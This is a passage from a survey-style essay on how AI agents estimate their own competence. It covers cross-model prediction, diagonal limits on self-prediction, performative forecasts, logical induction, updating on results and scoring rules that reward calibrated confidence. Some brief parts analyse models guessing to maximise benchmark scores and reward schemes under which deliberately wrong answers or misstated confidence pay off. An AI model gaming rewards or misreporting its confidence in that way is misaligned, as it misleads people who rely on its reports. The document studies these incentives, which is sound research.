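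This division makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem. But the advantage was small. When the researchers added a larger model as an observer, the gain in AUROC on the factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034. Judging by their percentages, the models' own activations had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is little better than guessing. Selecting disagreements also handicaps the observer, because any sign in its activations that it will itself succeed is misleading on these questions.

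Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect, with each of their two models giving slightly higher forecasts on questions that only it could answer. Forecasts seem to reflect mostly how difficult a question is for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), researchers asked models whether they would answer correctly. With one exception, which was nearly a tie, the average answer of all the models predicted a particular model's success better than that model's own answers did, even though the researchers had asked it 20 times.

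Two studies repeated the cross-prediction test on other kinds of behaviour and also found little advantage in self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how likely a change to a prompt was to change their answer. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model did have an advantage in predicting themselves.

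These models are small, and Binder and colleagues found almost no advantage in GPT-3.5 either, so larger models might still do better. But larger models also make simple mistakes in predicting their own behavior. Zeng and colleagues added a short piece of misleading information to a word problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved. When asked beforehand, both models predicted that the addition would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini's in all ten.

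### Observers with a record

An observer can also learn from past results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a predictor on records of which questions models had answered correctly. This predictor was more accurate about two models' success on a broad exam than predictors trained on each model alone. In another comparison, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging whether Llama's answers were right. This might have been because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, but the researchers still found little sign of private knowledge when they withheld Llama's responses. The demand-based profiles of Zhou and colleagues also predict a model's success from the outside.

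Even a record of only successes can be informative, because it may show how the agent succeeded. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts in which two models had solved the same easy task, and to judge which model was more capable. From many such judgments and the known abilities of older models, the researchers estimated how well 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. They measured ability on the scale of item response theory.

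The table shows the average squared error of these estimates. The first column of figures is for a baseline that estimates every new model's ability as the average ability of the older ones.

| Ability estimated | Baseline | Transcripts from the same domain | Transcripts from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Cybersecurity 0.35, science 1.59, mathematics 2.52 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Coding 0.33, science 0.94, mathematics 1.16 |
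| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | Coding or cybersecurity, 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | Coding or cybersecurity, 0.08 to 0.31 |

Transcripts of coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did. The mathematics and science transcripts did not predict coding and cybersecurity ability significantly better than the baseline. One possible reason is that an agent working with tools has to plan, interpret results and recover from mistakes, and a correct exam answer shows less of this. The domains also differ in subject matter, so the experiment can't establish the reason. Still, the result suggests that for an agent that works across many domains, records of long practical tasks may be more useful than the same number of exam answers.

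These judgements estimate a model's general level in a domain, so they don't indicate which particular tasks it will fail. They also depend on new models resembling old ones. When models that reason at length appeared in early 2025, judges calibrated on older models underestimated their ability in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest form of item response theory, an error of that size turns a true 50% chance of success on a task into a forecast of 5% to 11%. Judges can also favour the appearance of skill. In one physics example, they preferred a solution for its explicit derivation and missed an error in it.

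### When to ask the agent

An agent's estimate can still be accurate when it is based on general knowledge, and asking for it takes little effort. It is useful in practice if it improves on a forecast based on the agent's past results.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its questions about minor painters. A forecaster that always states 60% gets a Brier score of 0.24. If the agent feels sure about half the questions and passes 80% of those but only 40% of the others, a forecaster that uses its reports of confidence can improve the score to 0.20. The agent's past record can't separate these two groups if it contains nothing about the individual painters. Evidence from Ashuach and colleagues suggests that an agent's own state is most likely to help with memory for facts. Self-report may also help just after an update, while the record still describes the old version, although Binder and colleagues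 showed this only for short answers.

A record of an agent's past behaviour is usually a better guide to its general tendencies than the agent's own account. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could read their own measured history. But another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same history, and the models were no better at using their own history than another model's.

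An agent can also consult such a record, or use a separate predictor trained on it as a tool. The agent could include its own confidence among the predictor's inputs, and the predictor could learn from results how much to weight that confidence in each domain. The agent would then have an accurate estimate of its competence even if it had no privileged access.

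## What logic and limited computation rule out

A predictor that an agent can consult about its own behavior will be wrong about some tasks, however many results it has learned from. Suppose the task is to output 0 or 1, whichever the agent does not predict it will output. An agent that follows this instruction outputs 1 if the predictor returns 0, and 0 if it returns 1, so either prediction is false.

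The agent performs this task perfectly, though, so a forecast of certain success would be right. An agent can be wrong about what it will do and still be right about whether it will succeed. For either prediction, success or failure, to be wrong, the task must be slightly different: the agent must fail if it predicts success and succeed if it predicts failure.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing used this kind of reasoning, known as a diagonal argument, in 1936. He showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the proof as a story about an agent that contradicts a prediction:

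1. Assume there is a subroutine, PREDICT, that always determines correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Write a program A that takes the code of any program B and asks PREDICT whether B halts when its input is its own code.
3. If the answer is yes, A runs for ever. If the answer is no, A halts.
4. Give A its own code as input.

A runs forever if PREDICT returns "halts" and halts if PREDICT returns "doesn't halt". Either answer is wrong, so PREDICT cannot exist.

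The result also applies to competence. A reliable agent asked to run a program and report when it finishes, with no time limit, will succeed if and only if the program halts. A method that could determine for every task whether the agent will succeed would therefore solve the halting problem. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) gives a similar argument about an agent's choices, and *Physical unknowables* extends it to any deterministic system that can run arbitrary programs, so the unpredictability does not depend on chance. Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing Test for Free Will*, argues that people feel they have free will because their own decisions are unpredictable in this way.

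These proofs rule out a single method that is right about every program, but they allow one that is right about nearly all the tasks an agent receives. They also assume unlimited time, whereas competence depends on a budget. With a budget, anyone can settle the question by running the agent until it finishes or the budget runs out.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) claims that an agent cannot compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. The claim covers arbitrary deterministic environments in which small errors grow, and it requires accuracy from every possible starting point. The paper gives only a proof sketch. Even if the claim is correct, a weather service can check how accurate its five-day forecasts have been.

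Diagonal arguments also don't prevent one agent from predicting another. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Alice predicts what Bob will do and puts her prediction in a sealed envelope. Bob opens it only after he has acted, so he can't read the prediction and then defy it. The operator of an artificial agent can take the same precaution by having a second copy of the model make the forecast and keeping the forecast out of the first copy's prompt.

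### The cost of simulating oneself

Running the agent to see whether it succeeds takes as long as the task itself, but a faster method can't always be right. If a forecaster always finishes within a minute, an agent with two minutes can run the forecaster on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The time hierarchy theorem in computer science rests on a similar argument, and *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* notes that, because of this theorem, predicting an agent's choices might take as much computation as the agent uses to make them.

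This limit, too, concerns the worst case, and many computations have shortcuts. An agent that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time performs about a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. Forecasting success can be easier still, because the forecaster needs only a probability, not the answer. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia predicted success on factual questions well above chance before the model had written a word.

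Simulation is most useful when failure would be worse than spending the extra computation. An agent would waste computation if it estimated its success rate from twenty trial runs before a bug fix that it can attempt and test, but the estimate might be worthwhile before it deletes a company's old database.

Exact self-simulation also never finishes if the forecast is part of the agent's procedure. An agent that begins every task by simulating itself would have to simulate an agent that begins by simulating itself, and so on. It can stop this by simulating only the attempt and leaving out the forecast, but the simulation is then no longer exact if the forecast affects how the agent works.

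### Agents inside their own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

AIXI, a well-known theory of ideal agents, describes agents that, like Alexei, are separate from their environment. It considers every environment that a program could compute and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it isn't part of any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also leaves out any world containing a second AIXI, and proposes a framework for embedded agents instead. These omissions matter because, as Demski and Garrabrant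 note, several guarantees about learning fail when the true world is not among an agent's hypotheses.

An agent can have a complete description of itself. A program can reproduce its own source code by a technique called quining, and an agent could keep a copy of its weights on a disk. But an agent can have this description without knowing what it will do. It can't keep a running, step-by-step model of its whole state inside that state and still have room for anything else, so it has to rely on a summary, such as a competence profile.

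Certainty about one's own behaviour also causes trouble. One might calculate an agent's competence at a task as

P(success | attempt) = P(success and attempt) / P(attempt)

If the agent is certain that it will decline the task, the formula becomes 0/0, so the agent can't use it to decide whether declining was a good idea.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof of how much money each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

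The reason is that in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true. A proof of this statement would make the agent take the $5, which would make the statement true. The logician Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and the agent eventually finds it.

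Present-day agents don't choose by searching for proofs, but they could make a similar mistake. If an agent believes it would fail at organic synthesis and so never attempts it, it will never find evidence against that belief. More thinking doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, but this agent can test its belief by occasionally attempting a synthesis.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent's confidence can affect its success. For example, it might check its work less carefully when it feels sure. Suppose that when it states confidence p, its chance of success is

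f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p

Suppose an agent's forecast of its own success affects how often it succeeds, so that stating a probability p leads to a success rate of f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. If it states 90%, it succeeds 54% of the time. If it then states 54%, it succeeds 68% of the time. An accurate forecast has to remain true after the agent has made it, so p must equal f(p). The only solution, called a fixed point, is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites work from 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon for the idea that correct forecasts are fixed points.

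Other relationships between confidence and success can have several fixed points or none. The last column of the table shows what happens if an agent keeps replacing its forecast with its latest success rate.

| Chance of success when the agent states p | Accurate forecasts | Result of repeated updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.4p | 0.64 | Settles at 0.64 |
| 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | None | Alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 |
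| 0.2 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Stays at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the first forecast |

The second row could describe an agent whose supervisor helps only when the agent states less than 50% confidence. The agent succeeds 80% of the time with help and 30% of the time alone, so any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. The third row could describe an agent that gives up early when its confidence is low. Both of its accurate forecasts are self-fulfilling, so an agent that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that leads to more successes.

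If f is continuous (has no jumps), at least one accurate forecast exists. At p = 0 the success rate can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. If changing the forecast also always changes the success rate by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount, there is exactly one accurate forecast, and repeated updating leads to it. In the first row the fraction is 0.4, so each update reduces the error by 60%.

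Randomising the report can remove a jump. If the agent in the second row adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to its estimate before reporting it, the chance that the report falls below 0.5 and brings help declines smoothly from 1 at an estimate of 0.4 to 0 at an estimate of 0.6. With an estimate of 0.514, the agent gets help about 43% of the time and succeeds in 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 51.4%, of its tasks. The estimate is accurate only on average over the random reports, because once the report is known, the chance of success is still either 80% or 30%.

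A conditional forecast avoids the problem without randomness. The agent could state "80% with help, 30% without", which is correct whether or not the supervisor helps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* compares such forecasts to climate projections that give a temperature for each pollution scenario. This works here because the forecast affects success only through the supervisor's decision. If stating a high number also made the agent careless, the forecast would need a condition for that too.

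Even when an accurate forecast exists, the usual scores may not reward it. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. But in the first row of the table, the expected score is 0.2296 at the accurate forecast of 0.64 and slightly better (lower), 0.2278, at 0.61. An agent that states 61% will succeed 66% of the time, so it is underconfident, but its outcomes are easier to predict because it succeeds more often. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule can have this fault. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point.

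### A market in mathematical statements

Whether a fixed program will pass a fixed test is already determined, but an agent may not have had time to work it out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, because under its rules anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. The digits of π follow from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would already have to know all of them.

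Garrabrant and colleagues replace this standard with a weaker one based on a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process publishes proofs day by day. The traders are all the strategies computable in polynomial time, which roughly means the time needed doesn't grow explosively from day to day.

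A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. For example, if the market always sold "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day. It would risk a few dollars until the proof appeared and then gain 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute these prices. On day n, their algorithm does the following:

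1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every trader.
2. Make versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and scale down their trades so that none can lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all these versions into one large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

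The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

The fourth step works only if suitable prices exist, and they might not for statements about the market itself. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would be stable, just as the agent in the second row of the table had no accurate forecast. A similar remedy is to require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. Then, between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once.

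### What a logical inductor eventually knows

Several theorems follow from the fact that nobody can exploit the market. They concern infinite sequences of statements that a program can generate efficiently. The reasoner gives a probability for statement n on day n. If an agent is a fixed program and a computer can check its work, the statements "the agent passes test n" could form such a sequence.

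- **Calibration.** Suppose that each statement can be proved or disproved, and that infinitely many get a probability between, say, 75% and 85%. If the share of true statements among these settles down to a limit, the limit lies in the same range. If the share never settles, it still keeps returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it.
- **Introspection.** If the reasoner's probability for statement n lies clearly inside a given range, its probability for "my probability is in this range" approaches 1. If it lies clearly outside, that probability approaches 0. The margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks to nothing over time.
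- **Self-trust.** Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement more than 95% probability, it gives the statement at least about 95% now.

The condition in the calibration theorem matters, as an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows. Statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a distant digit of π determines whether a whole block is true or false. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give each statement 50%, but after a block of a billion true statements, its calibration will look terrible. Something similar could happen to an agent if one broken tool caused thousands of failures. A stronger theorem rules out lasting bias if the reasoner can learn whether earlier statements were true before it judges the next one.

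Logical inductors can also handle the kind of self-reference that the diagonal argument uses. When a logical inductor is given a sequence of statements of the form "today I will give this statement a probability below 80%", its probabilities approach 80%. They get so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% they will fall on.

A logical inductor can form useful beliefs about whether programs halt, despite the halting problem. If a program can efficiently generate other programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect each of them to halt, often long before anyone could finish running it. For programs that never halt, it may never become certain that they run forever, but it learns to assign almost no probability to their halting within any time limit that a program can compute.

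These guarantees describe only what happens eventually. The computation needed for each day's prices is finite but grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take any provable statement and calculate a day after which the inductor's probability for it stays above 99%, because such a program could determine which statements are provable. A logical inductor might therefore be badly calibrated for the entire time that matters to a user.

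The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by brute force. If the traders deal in 100 statements, it may have to check about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false for each set of prices it considers. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm doesn't choose which questions to focus on, and so lacks metacognition in that sense. Their result shows that accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs are logically possible, but it doesn't give agents a usable method.

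### Calibration without certainty

An agent can be calibrated on ordinary tasks without any of this machinery. Suppose its tasks come from a stable mix and it always gives its success rate on its last 1,000 graded tasks as its forecast. About 95% of the time, that forecast will be within about 3 percentage points of its true success rate, even if no individual result was predictable.

Tasks designed to make the agent's forecasts wrong can't add much to the difference between its average confidence and its success rate if they are rare. If they make up 1% of all tasks, they can add at most one percentage point, even if the agent's forecasts for them are all completely wrong.

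This kind of calibration doesn't show which tasks the agent will fail, but the impossibility proofs set no general limit on how well confidence signals can predict those failures for the tasks people usually send. A more practical difficulty is that the agent's abilities and mix of tasks may change before it has collected 1,000 results.

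## Learning from results while abilities change

Suppose an agent believes that it passes 80% of tasks of some kind, and then it passes only two of the next eight. How far it should lower its estimate depends on how much evidence it had for the 80%. The agent can use partial pooling, with its own earlier estimate in place of the average from related domains. If the 80% is worth 8 successes and 2 failures, adding the new results gives

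(8 + 2) / (10 + 8) = 10/18, or about 56%

A belief worth 80 successes and 20 failures would only fall to 76%.

Now suppose the agent got new tools just before the eight tasks. Its results with the old tools are then weaker evidence of what it can do. If it halves their weight, they count as 4 successes and 1 failure, and the estimate becomes

(4 + 2) / (5 + 8) = 6/13, or about 46%

Halving the weight of old results is a judgement, and the right discount differs between domains. Giving an agent a calculator may make its old arithmetic results nearly uninformative but leave its translation results as informative as before.

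Sometimes nobody tells the agent that its abilities have changed, and it has to infer this from its results. If nothing has changed, an agent whose belief is equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures should expect to pass two or fewer of eight tasks only about 1.3% of the time. A run that bad is a reason to suspect a change, but if the agent tracks a thousand such domains, about 13 of them will have one by chance.

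### Nine contracts

Liu and colleagues cite research finding that people, even three-year-olds, can become better at judging themselves through training or experience. It is less clear to what extent feedback helps language models do the same.

Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a Python program. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed. All of this stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its results without any change to its weights.

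The researchers chose the tasks so that half were solvable. They used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

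Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with an average forecast above 50%. But by the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

The extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. AUROC rose only slightly for most of these models, and for Sonnet 3.5 it didn't rise at all. The average profit per contract is

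½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract, even if it still ranks the tasks the same way. Acceptance rates fell much further than stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

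Some of this caution may have come from the instructions. The prompt told models that failing an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and "should be more judicious in the future". The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning, which might have helped models learn from their failures. Because all the models had solved the same tasks and failed the same others, a model could tell the two groups apart by general difficulty, without knowing anything specific to itself.

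Some overconfidence on the ninth contract would also be reasonable. An agent that starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and then passes four of eight contracts, should still give itself a 67% chance on the next one. Declining contracts distorts the evidence further. The model that accepts 70% of solvable and 30% of unsolvable contracts passes 70% of those it accepts. If it took that as its success rate on every contract it was offered, its estimate would be 20 points too high, because only half of those contracts are solvable.

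### Revising confidence without feedback

An agent might also learn something about its competence from doing a task, even if nobody tells it the results. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people and chatbots. In separate studies, they guessed what sketches depicted, answered trivia questions, and answered questions about a university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's.

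After a short practice round with feedback, participants predicted their score in the main round. They received no feedback during the main round, and afterwards estimated how many answers they had got right. The table shows the average difference between actual scores and the estimates made before and after the main round. Each study had more than 100 people, and the researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on the other tasks. Some chatbot versions changed between studies.

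| | Sketches (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

On the sketches, people's estimates improved and both chatbots' got worse. Gemini guessed fewer than one sketch correctly on average, but it had predicted a score of 10 and afterwards estimated that it had scored 14. Based on this study, Cash and colleagues suggested that people have a unique ability to learn about their own performance, perhaps because they can sense how a task is going. The trivia results don't fit this well, because both Claude models' estimates improved and people's did not.

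A simpler explanation may be that people and each model habitually revise their estimates in one direction, without any learning. On average, people and Haiku lowered their estimates in every study they took part in, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question both times. This made the estimate more accurate on trivia, where Sonnet had underrated itself by two questions, and less accurate on the university questions, where its prediction had been almost exactly right. Two or three studies are too few to establish such a habit.

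A model's estimate of the total can also improve even if the model can't tell which of its answers are right. Haiku's estimate improved on trivia, though its confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance.

### Why competence keeps changing

Even an agent that learns well from its results may be learning about a system that no longer exists. Several things can make its beliefs about itself outdated:

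- **Weights.** An update can make a model worse at some tasks, as when OpenAI's new version of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the original. Training an agent to assess itself is also an update, so it may alter the ability in question.
- **Tools.** A new search engine or harness can make tasks easier or harder.
- **Budget.** An agent that passes most of its tasks with 70 tool calls may pass far fewer with 20.
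- **Memory.** Notes from earlier tasks can help an agent, but a note such as "I can't open spreadsheets" may remain after somebody has fixed the problem.
- **Training text.** A model learns from text written before its own release, so what it reads about language models mostly describes earlier and weaker ones.

Changing the harness alone can have a large effect on an agent's success rate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set length of time, and counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. GPT-6 Astra was on time in 61% of its runs in Codex, OpenAI's harness, but in only 27% on the same tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Claude Code runs also went through an outside service, which may have contributed to the difference. An agent that relied on its Codex record would have overestimated its success rate in Claude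 Code by 34 percentage points.

An agent can account for unannounced changes in its abilities by giving older results less weight. Each time it gets a new result, it multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a number slightly below 1. The table shows the trade-off for an agent with a success rate of about 50%.

| Multiplier | Typical error from chance | Results needed to correct half of a sudden change |
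|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 points | 7 |
| 0.99 | 4 points | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1 point | 693 |

A system with one job can collect 69 results quickly. A broad agent would have to complete about half a million tasks to collect 69 results in a domain that receives one in every 7,500 requests, and it would probably have changed again by then. It therefore has to use results from one domain to update its estimates in others.

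### Predicting one's own progress

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent that does this while it is still learning. The agent is a small language model, with 248 million parameters, that learns by trial and error. It uses estimates of its own competence to decide what to practise. Practice is wasted on goals that it always achieves and on goals that are impossible, so it looks for goals where its competence is changing:

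learning progress = |competence now − competence some time ago|

The absolute value means that the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The method repeats these steps:

1. Attempt a goal and record whether the attempt succeeded.
2. Train a competence estimator on the most recent attempts only. The estimator is a separately trained version of the same language model, which reads a description of the goal and outputs a chance of success.
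3. Save the estimator's weights, along with a number of older versions.
4. Compare the newest version's estimate for each goal with an older version's to get the learning progress.
5. Choose the next goal, usually with a probability proportional to its learning progress and otherwise at random. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Because the estimator takes the goal's description as input, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals. Training the estimator only on recent attempts keeps old results from affecting its estimates once the agent has improved.

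Gaven and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world described in text, where the agent could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. The agent made 500,000 attempts at 25,000 goals, an average of only 20 per goal. About 80% of the goals were impossible, such as raising a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants. The hardest goals, those involving carnivores, made up only 0.1%.

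MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of achievable goals. Neither choosing goals at random nor tracking each goal from its own results achieved this. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which made them easy to avoid.

On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's competence estimates were off by 11 points on average, compared with 9 for the expert groups. The method that tracked each goal separately was off by 53 points because it assigned a success rate of zero to every new goal. MAGELLAN's largest error was 30 points, on carnivores.

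In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was learning about carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN applied its estimates to the new goals and did about as well as the expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, the expert groups helped it find something to learn sooner than MAGELLAN did.

These results show that an agent can track its changing abilities over thousands of goals without testing itself on each one. But the simulation scored every attempt reliably, and the possible goals belonged to only four families. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

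### Beliefs from old text

MAGELLAN's estimator learned from the agent's own results, but a language model also gets beliefs about itself from its training text, and these can be mistaken. Some of the most direct evidence of this comes from asking models how long their work will take.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. On six longer tasks that used tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-5 also judged duration by how hard a task looked. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder took less time, it picked the slower task in only two.

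Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from text how long tasks take people, but can't observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. This explanation fits the GPT models better than the two small open models in the study, which typically underestimated how long they took.

More recent agents still make this mistake. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 usually overestimated how long tasks would take. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

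Neither study varied the training text, so they can't show whether descriptions of older AI systems cause the error. Descriptions of human work could have the same effect. Beliefs based on weaker systems should also make a model underestimate its chance of success, but Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested. A model that based its expectations on human experts might make both mistakes, expecting to take hours and to succeed. Researchers could test this conjecture by training copies of a model on different mixtures of text about people and about older AI systems, then comparing their forecasts of success and duration.

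An agent that can see a record of its own work can base such estimates on that record instead of its training text. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Removing the time information from the transcript made the typical error about five times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 times for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable. An agent could store these durations along with its successes and failures, and use them to forecast how long similar tasks will take.

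## Training self-assessment and carrying it to new domains

A record of past results can improve an agent's forecasts without changing the agent. Developers can also train the model to judge its chances of success, but the usual way of testing models works against this because it favours confident answers.

### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by leaving a blank, so she should always guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under the exam's scoring, even a random date would earn 1/365 of a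 point on average, more than "I don't know" would.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. If developers select models by these scores, they will tend to select models that guess. Adding one test that gives credit for admitting ignorance won't change this much while the other tests still penalize it.

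They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline. With a threshold of 75% it costs 3 points (the paper says 2, which is a slip). By varying the threshold, an evaluator can check whether a model's willingness to answer follows its chance of being right, without asking it for a percentage.

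This argument shows what a model that maximised its score would do. The paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in present models comes from scoring.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did make such a comparison. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Their reward is

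reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, so the model again does best by reporting the true probability, q = p, which earns it p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.16 on average.

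Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence reports can also reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward were c (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. If the model gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported that chance honestly, it would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better to write nonsense and report 0%, which would earn 0. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed the one point for being right.

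With this reward, an agent gains less from improving in its weakest domains than from the same improvement in its strongest. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds about 0.09. With one point per right answer, both improvements would add 0.05.

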